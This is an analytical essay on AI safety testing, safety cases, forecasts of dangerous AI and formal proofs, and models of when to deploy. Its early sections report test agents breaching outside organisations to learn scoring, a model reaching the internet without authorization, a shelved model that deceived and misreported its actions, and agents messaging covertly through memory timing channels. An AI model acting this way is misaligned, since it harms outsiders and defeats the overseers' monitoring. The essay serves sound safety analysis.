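Testing a model for dangerous behaviour means giving it some opportunity to behave dangerously. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber abilities broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently in large part to learn how the test was scored. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

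To support an upper bound of one in a million on a system's failure rate, a tester has to give it three million chances to fail. If the true rate is one in a million, she should expect three failures along the way. That is acceptable if a failure only ruins a test bench, but if it harms outsiders, the testing itself exposes them to much of the risk it is meant to rule out. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, accepts that the risks of testing models inside the company grow as the models become more capable.

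Making the tests safer has delayed research and required more computing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that after the July incident, OpenAI paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, and stopped many research tasks until it could move them to more secure systems. Its new monitoring added an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed for the activity it watched. Staff were to pause any activity that set off a serious alert unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

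On 20 September, a research model in training gained limited, unauthorized access to the internet. Mint reports that the monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, but that OpenAI did not stop the run until about two and a half hours later. That response took far longer than the August rules allowed. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and resumed training on 1 October.

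Since then OpenAI has trained frontier models without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents now practise in an "offline world" of stored web pages, which OpenAI considers sufficient for most evaluation too. This protects outsiders, but it makes the tests less like real use, because customers will use these agents on live websites. Models may also recognise a test more easily when it uses stored pages. It is hard to make tests both more realistic and more tightly contained.

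### What tests found without a specification

The case for testing is strongest where nobody can write a specification, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a good example. On 28 September 2026 the company said that it had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". In internal tests the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, or used outside tools when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it was also more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had done.

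No one has a formal definition of staying within the scope of a request. If a user asks an agent to tidy a folder, deleting duplicates may be what she wants or a serious overstep, depending on the files. People can still read the record of what an agent did and judge whether it went too far. OpenAI scored two models on the same tasks and could see that the new one was worse, without stating a rule that covers all tasks. Requiring proof before deployment would also have blocked GPT-6.1 Astra, but it would have blocked every earlier model as well.

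The tests also revealed a trade-off that a specification might have hidden, since a model that persists for longer is more useful but also more likely to exceed a limit. Jain said that the developers had been trying to reduce "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult.

The decision is weaker evidence about how a company would act under pressure. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi credits OpenAI for making the decision and announcing it openly. He also records that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described it as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. Safety and profit therefore both favored the decision. It would be harder to hold back a model that customers love but that fails a safety test. GPT-6.1 Astra was also deceptive in ways that its testers noticed, so its failure is weak evidence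 about whether they would catch a model that hid its deception better.

Testing can also reveal dangers nobody had thought of. Before OpenAI resumed training in October, it had teams of agents try to break out of its rebuilt systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software uses. According to Engadget, some agents that were supposed to be isolated also found a way to exchange messages through timing effects in a processor's memory. A proof of isolation can easily miss such a channel, because the usual mathematical model of a computer describes what a program computes but not how long each step takes. Once testers find the channel, engineers can add timing to the model or close the channel directly.

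All this happened within two weeks of the September incident, whereas verifying xv6, a far smaller system, took 102 days even with AI help. Testing can be repeated quickly for each new model, which matters when companies release several a year, and outsiders can add their own tests. The Straits Times reports that in a pilot review earlier in 2026, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses that OpenAI had missed. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has since repaired the flaws in its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

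### Safety cases as a middle course

A developer can offer more than a set of passed tests, without waiting for a complete proof, by making a safety case, which is a structured argument from several kinds of evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety cases come from industries in which accidents can kill. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry recommended that every operator in British waters submit a safety case to the regulator. Operators then had to explain why their platforms were safe, instead of inspectors having to prove that they were dangerous.

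A safety case for training an AI model might claim that the training will not harm anyone outside the company. It would divide this into narrower claims, each with its own evidence:

- The model seldom tries to leave its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it works. Behavioural tests are the main evidence, weakened by whatever is known about evaluation awareness.
- The sandbox holds if the model does try. Red teams can attack it, and engineers can prove that its kernel keeps programs apart.
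- A monitor stops the run in time if the sandbox fails. Staff can plant violations and measure how many the monitor detects, and how quickly people respond.

A safety case puts the burden of showing safety on the developer, as a demand for proof would, but it can rest on the kinds of evidence that exist today. It also makes partial proofs useful, since a theorem about a kernel can support one claim in the argument far better than any number of tests.

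On 29 September 2026, the day after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model's attempts at tasks are scored. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, OpenAI recommends that developers penalise cheating, keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and pause a run automatically when a monitor detects serious misbehaviour. It also recommends that they track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which such recognition blocks further progress. The programs that score a model should not see its written reasoning, under the guidelines, since a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning might learn to hide its intentions.

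OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. The guidelines also left out deployment. Zvi was unsure whether the plan would be enough, but thought that fully carrying it out would put the industry far ahead of where it was.

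By November OpenAI said it had begun to use safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. During training, when least is known about a model's behaviour, the company relies most on sandboxes and monitoring. As the model gains wider access, the company relies more on the model behaving well. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases.

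Several layers of protection are better than one, but you can multiply their failure rates only if they fail independently. Suppose the model's training, the sandbox and the monitor each fail to stop one dangerous attempt in 100. One attempt in a million gets past all three if they fail independently, but one in 100 does if they all fail on the same attempts. Engineers once hoped to make aircraft software ultra-reliable by having separate teams write several versions and taking the majority output. Experiments showed that the versions failed together more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone, according to Littlewood and Strigini. A capable model trying to get past the protections may likewise find attempts that are hard for every layer to stop. Butler and Finelli add that no feasible experiment can establish independence at very low failure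 rates, so a safety case that assumes it still depends on a claim that testing cannot confirm.

A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that its safety case had overlooked the danger, largely because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. AI companies could make the same mistake, since each has a record of earlier releases to point to. They also have no equivalent of the oil industry's regulator. OpenAI's own advisers may review its decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees those decisions. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, but it would still belong to the industry.

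OpenAI has proposed applying the same burden of argument before a company builds a model. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November, in a call for industry-wide limits, the company suggested that developers first show they have sufficient safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. To compare models, OpenAI would use *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other evaluations. Developers calculate perplexity from the probabilities the model assigns, so it avoids the dispute over how to score cheating. But a model's skill at predicting text does not show what it will do with a set of tools, so developers still have to observe it using them.

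## Forecasts of whether proofs will arrive in time

If developers have to show sufficient safeguards before they build a model, as OpenAI suggested in November 2026, proofs can help only if they are ready by then. That depends on the *danger date*, when AI becomes so dangerous that good test results no longer justify using it, and the *proof date*, when researchers can supply guarantees that cover the danger. Forecasters have published many estimates that bear on the danger date but very few of the proof date.

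### Forecasts of the danger date

Most forecasters do not predict danger directly. They predict when AI will reach some level of ability, and they choose very different levels.

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a research group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence within a year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a *Superhuman AI Researcher* will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Roughly, this is AI that an AI company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could use only one or the other. Such a system might build successors faster than people could test them, so its arrival is a reasonable stand-in for the danger date, though it need not cause any harm.

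The group's forecasts moved much earlier during 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median for an easier milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. A forecaster's median is the date by which they give the event an even chance of happening. The milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In August, Kokotajlo gave the Superhuman AI Researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029. Less than three months later, the whole group expected it in 2027.

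Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that their original forecasting method had "huge weaknesses". It extrapolated METR's time horizons, but it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to a fully automated programmer. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds programmers up. Suppose AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, a gain of 0.5 over their normal speed. If that gain doubled every six months, it would reach 4 after 18 months, and programmers would be five times as fast. If it doubled only once a year, this would take three years. The forecast is therefore very sensitive to a growth rate that researchers have measured only briefly.

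The November forecast followed a report by METR. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company's AI was improving very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping with the work. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it called proprietary, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. The estimate surprised even specialists. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

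The AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). The group found that measurable progress that year ran at about 65 percent of the pace in its scenario, and later raised the figure to about 75 percent. If progress continued at 65 percent of that pace, the scenario's leap to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. The scenario was too fast for 2025, but by less than many of the group's critics expected.

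Ramez Naam, a writer on technology, thinks it is still much too early. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own work. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can score, while real work is messy. This is a good reason to distrust the extrapolations. But he uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which has not released the same detail, so his evidence and METR's mostly cover different companies and could both be right.

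Other people who follow the subject closely fall between these positions. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or a government would be overthrown. Mother Jones reports that most people in AI safety still expect such risks in a few years rather than a few months. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives a somewhat under 50 percent chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027, but if nobody slows down, he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

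Larger groups of forecasters give later dates for broader milestones. In July 2026 Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Metaculus defines each milestone by a list of tests. The list for the second, harder milestone includes assembling a model car, and a system could fail that test but still be very good at breaking into computers.

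The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a more demanding milestone. It surveyed experts and superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, on when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming that it happens before 2100. These dates are a poor guide to the danger date, because an AI could help to build a weapon, or attack a company as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, long before it could outperform such professionals in every one of these occupations. The panel also answered in April and May, before that attack and METR's report, and the institute thinks that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

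### Forecasts of the proof date

In 2022 David Dalrymple wrote the first version of the plan that became Safeguarded AI, and estimated that it would take 5 to 10 years. He recalled the estimate in the summer of 2026 on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in *Alignment with Awakening*, and said many people had thought it absurdly short. He said Connor Leahy, who then ran the AI safety start-up Conjecture, had told him the plan would take 30 to 60 years and was hopeless. Counted from 2022, Dalrymple's range runs from 2027 to 2032 and Leahy's from 2052 to 2082.

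Dalrymple now thinks that even his own range is too late for the original purpose. He said the method "would need to have been ready now" to stop anyone from deploying an extremely dangerous superintelligence. (The published transcript is automatic and contains errors, but he explains the point at enough length to leave little doubt about it.) He said the plan was still technically feasible, but he considers it infeasible to get everyone with enough computing power to use it. He had assumed international coordination, and he believes that a reported Chinese project to build its own advanced chipmaking machines has removed the incentive to coordinate.

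His schedule has not slipped much, since he still expects useful tools for world modelling by the end of 2027. But guarantees would require much more than these tools. By his own account, thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists, with help from AI, would have to audit a formal version of what people know about the physical world. For each task given to a confined superintelligence, someone would have to write a specification with perhaps 50 tie-breaking rules, so that only one answer is correct. He estimates that such tasks account for 5 to 12 percent of GDP. The container would also have to resist the most capable attackers, and he thinks achieving this will take a few more years. If "adequate guarantees" means all of this, 2027 is much too early and 2032 looks optimistic.

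Dalrymple nevertheless puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 5 percent, lower than he used to. His estimate rests on his expectation that many AI systems will turn out well-intentioned, not on proofs arriving in time. He expects this because recent models have given what he considers wise answers to his questions and because badly behaved products sell poorly. Well-intentioned systems could then defend people against rogue ones, and proofs would let them trust one another. He admits that he cannot convey his evidence for the models' wisdom to others.

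Two people's guesses, one of them reported secondhand, are weak evidence about when proofs will arrive. Dalrymple was also judging a plan he invented, though that makes his current pessimism more credible than his original optimism.

One forecast about part of the problem has already reached its target date. In 2024 Steve Omohundro, replying to Andrew Dickson's criticisms of formal verification, wrote that several experts expected AI systems to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. He believed such systems would "open the floodgates of safety and other applications".

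The prediction about theorems has come true by any reasonable standard. In issue 467 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes how an unreleased version of OpenAI's Astra solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science, ranging from high-dimensional geometry to lattice cryptography. Specialists said they cared a great deal about the answers, and few doctoral students solve even one such problem.

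Omohundro's belief about what would follow has been less accurate so far. AI has helped people verify a kernel and rebuild a verified compiler, which are advances in security, but similar advances have not yet reached systems that act in the physical world. One reason may be that proving a given statement is a different skill from deciding what to study. Clark also reports an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents managed the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results because the experiments were poorly motivated and lacked new ideas. The agents that helped verify xv6 had similar trouble inventing abstractions.

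A public wager on a physical device would be better evidence than most of these forecasts. For example, two people might bet on whether, by 2030, anyone will have built a DNA synthesiser that has a machine-checked proof that it cannot make sequences outside an approved list, and that a team of attackers cannot defeat in six weeks. They would have to agree in advance on what counts as a guarantee, which forecasters of the proof date have mostly left vague. The discussion of Dickson's essay did produce an offer to bet, but the result would have shown very little about when anyone will verify a machine. Omohundro had claimed that known physics completely describes everyday phenomena. A critic offered to bet at high odds that at least one common experience depends on physics nobody yet understands, and to let a broad consensus of physicists settle it.

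### A calculation with independent dates

Suppose the danger date is equally likely to be the start of 2028, 2032 or 2047. The first two are close to the Metaculus dates, and 2047 is the superforecasters' median. Suppose also that Dalrymple's original range is right, and that the proof date is equally likely to fall at any time from the start of 2027 to the start of 2032, whatever the danger date is.

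- If danger comes in 2028, proofs come first only if they arrive in the first of the five years, which has a probability of 1/5.
- If danger comes in 2032, proofs always come first.
- If danger comes in 2047, proofs always come first.

The overall probability is (0.2 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 73 percent. If proofs arrive only after 2050, as Leahy's range implies, the probability is zero. Someone who thought the two ranges equally likely would put the probability at about 37 percent.

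The assumed dates of danger matter just as much. Even with Dalrymple's range, the probability falls from 73 to 36 percent if 2028 gets a weight of 80 percent and the other two dates get 10 percent each. If danger is certain to come in the middle of 2027, the probability falls to 10 percent. These figures are not forecasts, but they show that people can honestly reach almost any answer between 0 and 73 percent, depending on which forecasters they trust.

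### What happens when AI speeds up both

The calculation also treats the dates as independent, which they are not. The same progress that brings danger closer also produces systems that write better proofs. To see how much this matters, keep the three danger dates and let the proof date follow each of them at a fixed distance:

| Proof date | Chance that proofs come first if the dates are linked | Chance if the same dates are independent |
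|---|---|---|
| One year before danger (2027, 2031 or 2046) | 100% | 67% |
| Two years after danger (2030, 2034 or 2049) | 0% | 33% |

In the bottom row, treating the dates as independent gives proofs a one in three chance of arriving before the danger, because proofs might arrive in 2030 and the danger in 2032 or 2047. If the dates are linked, proofs never arrive first, because an AI that makes them possible in 2030 has already become dangerous in 2028. When the link is this tight, whether proofs arrive in time depends on the lag between the two events and not on the year of either.

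The lag depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. Suppose that, at the pace of a few years ago, dangerous AI would be T years away. The remaining work on proofs consists of A years that go faster as AI improves, such as writing proofs, and H years that do not, such as agreeing on specifications, auditing world models and installing equipment. If AI progress speeds up by a factor of s, and the first kind of work speeds up equally, danger arrives after T/s years and proofs after A/s + H years. Proofs come first only if

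s < (T − A)/H

With invented values of T = 4, A = 2 and H = 1.5, the limit is about 1.33. At the old pace, proofs would arrive after three and a half years, six months before the danger. If progress were twice as fast, proofs would arrive a year earlier, after two and a half years, but the danger would arrive after two, so the proofs would be six months too late.

Under the formula, halving A, for example with a better proof-writing system, raises the limit to 2, while halving H by making specifications quicker to write and audit raises it to about 2.67. This supports ARIA's decision to leave the training of proof-writing systems to commercial companies and spend its money on tools.

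H varies greatly between kinds of guarantee. For a small kernel such as xv6, H is a matter of months, so developers could have proofs about the software that confines an AI before most of the forecast danger dates. For a power grid, H includes the time needed to model the equipment and persuade an operator to trust the model. For an AI's honesty, nobody can estimate H because no one has written the specification. A forecast of whether proofs will arrive in time is therefore of little use unless the forecaster specifies what they are meant to prove.

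### Attempts to postpone the danger

People can also try to postpone the danger date. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Clark reprints in full. They warned that capabilities might soon improve too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing progress. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not call for a stop or a pause. They wanted the option to slow progress later, so the statement does not itself postpone the danger date. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories acknowledged that no company could risk slowing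 down alone.

Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to improve alignment. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of badly aligned agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He said he had seen little point in a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them.

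That argument is sound for people who learn by testing models, but it applies less well to proofs. A team modelling a power grid or a supply chain in 2023 did not need a dangerous AI to study, so it could have used the extra years, though with far less help from AI than a team has now. Amodei wants time for the empirical approach and does not propose waiting for proofs.

The concrete delays proposed or adopted so far are much shorter than a year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed a legal waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic would try a voluntary 14-day version. It had also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.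 Amodei called this delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate what these steps would achieve. In the model, the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime, though he thinks the model slightly understates the effect. The waiting periods delay them more, because they interrupt the loop in which each model helps to build the next. Even so, the mathematician Olle Häggström thought 14 days hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that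 six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level, and six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks.

MIRI lost confidence that its mathematics would be ready in time and now works on much longer delays. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a halt led by the United States and China that could last for decades. They also estimate how soon someone else would catch up if fewer countries took part. The table shows their estimates beside Lifland's, which are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. "Research" refers to the Superhuman AI Researcher, and "office work" to AI that can do nearly all white-collar jobs.

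| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new frontier model | 2 weeks (research), 4 weeks (office work) | Lifland |
| 60 to 90-day wait for every new frontier model | 2 months (research), 3.5 to 5 months (office work) | Lifland |
| The United States halts alone | About 6 months | Scher and colleagues |
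| The United States and China halt, without enforcing it elsewhere | A couple of years | Scher and colleagues |
| Worldwide halt with enforcement | As long as it holds, potentially decades | Scher and colleagues |

The earlier calculation can be rerun with these delays added to the danger dates, again treating the dates as independent. With Dalrymple's range, a delay of five months raises the chance that proofs come first from 73 to 76 percent, two years raises it to 87 percent, and four years raises it to 100 percent. With Leahy's range, only the worldwide halt makes any difference, because the danger dates of 2028 and 2032 would have to move by at least 20 years for proofs to have a chance of coming first. Amodei's extra year or two could therefore help considerably if Dalrymple's original estimate is right, but the measures that companies have actually adopted would make little difference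 under either range.

A halt must also let work on proofs continue. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would let people keep using existing AI, and models from 2026 already write long proofs. The agreement would ban new training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and that limit.

These limits alone would not stay effective for as long as Leahy's range requires. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10^24 operations to train would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years, which is below the monitoring threshold. They therefore want to ban research into such algorithms as well, and to locate and monitor nearly all advanced AI chips. They acknowledge that the political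 will for this does not yet exist. Dalrymple thinks only a shocking accident might create it, but he considers a narrower agreement possible, in which the United States and China restrict their most capable models to vetted organisations.

Scher and colleagues think that a five-year pause would reduce the risk but might not be enough. Their suggested conditions for ending the halt include a field of alignment research with a years-long record of solving its problems, and an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, but they do not list a mathematical proof.

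## Models of the expected outcome of waiting and of going ahead

Even if a halt lasted until proofs were ready, the wait might do more harm than the proofs did good. Economists and philosophers have modelled the choice between using a risky AI soon and using a safer one later. Most of them were considering safety research in general, but their methods also apply to a developer deciding whether to wait for a proof.

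### A model with five inputs

Suppose a developer has an AI system that has passed its tests, and can either deploy it now or wait for a proof. A good outcome counts as 1 and a catastrophe as 0. The choice depends on five quantities:

- r is the risk of catastrophe if the developer deploys the tested system now.
- s is the risk that remains once there is a proof.
- d is the delay cost, as a share of the value of a good outcome.
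- q is the chance that a rival deploys first during the wait.
- k is the risk of catastrophe if the rival does.

The remaining risk s is above zero because the specification or the world model may be wrong. In 1954 American physicists expected a thermonuclear bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, as Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?*, and the fallout caused deaths. The designers' calculations had left out a reaction in one of the bomb's ingredients.

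Without rivals, going ahead scores 1 − r and waiting scores (1 − s)(1 − d). With invented values of 10 percent for r and 2 percent for s, going ahead scores 0.90. Waiting scores 0.97 if the delay costs 1 percent in all, and 0.88 if it costs 10 percent. Waiting is better if

d < (r − s)/(1 − s)

which here means a delay cost below about 8.2 percent. If the tested system had a risk of only 3 percent, the limit would be about 1 percent.

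The proof might never arrive, so suppose the developer waits for a fixed time and then deploys the tested system if there is still no proof. If waiting loses 1 percent of the outcome's value, this late deployment scores 0.89, hardly less than deploying at once, so the wait is worthwhile if the proof has more than about an 11 percent chance of arriving. If waiting loses 5 percent, the chance must be above 59 percent. Someone who doubts that proofs will arrive in time can therefore still favour waiting when the delay loses little value.

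With a rival, waiting scores

(1 − q)(1 − s)(1 − d) + q(1 − k)

If the rival's chance of deploying first (q) is 60 percent, and its system carries a 20 percent risk, the expected outcome of waiting falls from 0.97 to about 0.87, which is worse than going ahead. Even a perfect proof with no loss from delay would raise it only to 0.88, still worse than going ahead. Waiting is better only if q is below about 41 percent. But if the rival's system were no riskier than the developer's own, waiting would be better at any q below 100 percent.

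These figures assume that whoever deploys first determines the outcome. Suppose instead that the rival has a 60 percent chance of deploying its system whatever the developer does. This multiplies both scores by 0.88, giving 0.79 for going ahead and 0.85 for waiting, so waiting is better again. A dangerous rival is therefore a reason to deploy early only if there is reason to think that deploying first would stop the rival or make its system harmless.

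### What a year of delay costs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has analysed the harm of delay from two moral standpoints, with very different results. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he considered the people who might one day live around other stars. Even if each star supported only ten billion of them, every second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies would forgo more than ten trillion lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years loses less than 1 percent of what a lasting civilisation could achieve. Bostrom therefore concluded that safety matters more than haste, since reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same reasoning, the developer in the example could wait some 80 million years for its proof.

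This result depends on counting people who may never exist. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone who cares only about existing people would have to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that those people die of old age first. He worked out that balance in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

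He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cut death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, which would mean about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a risk x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below about 97 percent. If the technology adds only 20 years of life, the cut-off is 33 percent. Both figures compare launching now with never launching, so they do not show that a 90 percent risk is acceptable when a few years of work could reduce it.

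Bostrom's assumptions can also show how long a proof is worth waiting for. Deploying now at 10 percent risk gives an expected 1,260 years of life. After a wait of t years, a share x = e^(−t/40) of today's people are still alive, and deploying with a proof that lowers the risk to 2 percent gives an expected 40(1 − x) + 1,372x years. The two are equal when t is about three and a half years. Waiting one year for such a proof is better than deploying now if the tested system's risk is above about 4 percent. This threshold rises to 13 percent for a five-year wait and 46 percent for a 25-year wait.

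The answer also differs between people. On the same assumptions, someone with ten years left to live should wait about ten months for the proof, while someone with 60 years left should wait more than five years. Bostrom argues more generally that the old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

### Waiting while the risk falls

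A proof may cut the risk all at once, but most of Bostrom's paper concerns risk that falls gradually. Let p be the risk today and λ the rate at which safety work reduces it, so that the risk after t years is p × e^(−λt). Let m₀ be the annual death rate now (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The best time to launch is then

t = (1/λ) × ln[p(m₀ + λ)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or at once if the formula gives a negative number. In practice, this means waiting as long as another year would cut the risk by more than about 2.4 percentage points, or somewhat less if the risk is still high. A year's delay costs the lives of about one person in 40, and the fall in risk has to make up for that.

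If the risk starts at 20 percent and halves every year, the best wait is 2.6 years. If the same risk falls by only 10 percent a year, the best wait is eight months, because each year of waiting reduces the risk only slightly. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is 9.4 years.

The 2.4-point rule can mislead someone waiting for a proof if they apply it year by year. A project that brings no safety benefit for three years and then cuts the risk from 10 to 2 percent would fail the rule in its first year, even though it is worth the wait.

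The results also depend on how people value later years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best wait is eight months when a 20 percent risk falls by 10 percent a year. It lengthens to 2.6 years if people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best wait falls to zero. It rises again to 1.1 years if extra years of life matter less the more of them a person already has.

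In a more detailed version, Bostrom separates the years before anyone can build AGI from any pause between building it and deploying it. He expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have the finished system, because they can then study it directly and use it to help. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and safety improves by 5 percent a year until then, by 70 percent a year for the first few months of the pause, and by 25 percent over the following year, after which the rate drops back. A starting risk of 20 percent then justifies a pause of about nine months, and one of 50 percent a pause of 1.3 years. Bostrom's slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", describes this policy of building AGI quickly and then pausing before deployment.

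His case for initially moving quickly assumes that researchers learn most from the finished system. That assumption, like Amodei's argument about a pause in 2023, holds better for tests than for proofs.

Bostrom also models safety tests. The developer does not know the true risk, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk at that moment. In one scenario, tests double the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cut the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, they shorten the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent, but the outcome is still better on average because safe systems arrive sooner. These results assume that dangerous systems fail more tests than safe ones, which may not hold if the dangerous systems recognise the tests.

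Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong page expected people to quote its slogan as if it supported acceleration, although the calculation assumes away almost every moral and practical problem. A reply defended the calculation as one component of a fuller moral view. That defence is fair, and Bostrom himself writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But his figures, including the three and a half years, are not an answer for someone who also cares about future generations.

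### How much risk growth can justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster economic growth. In the simpler of his two models, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent annual risk of killing everyone. Americans value a year of life at about six times their annual consumption, and this ratio rises as they get richer. Under these assumptions, it is best to keep using the AI until the ratio reaches 10, the growth rate divided by the annual risk.

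How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, people should use the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold and carries a one in three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, which many economists consider more realistic, people should stop after four and a half years, at a total extinction risk of 4 percent. At an annual risk of 2 percent, they should not use the AI at all, since 10 divided by 2 is only 5.

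In the second model, adopting AI carries a one-time risk and may also halve the death rate. The table gives the highest risk worth taking. The coefficient γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more. When γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same value.

| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
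| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

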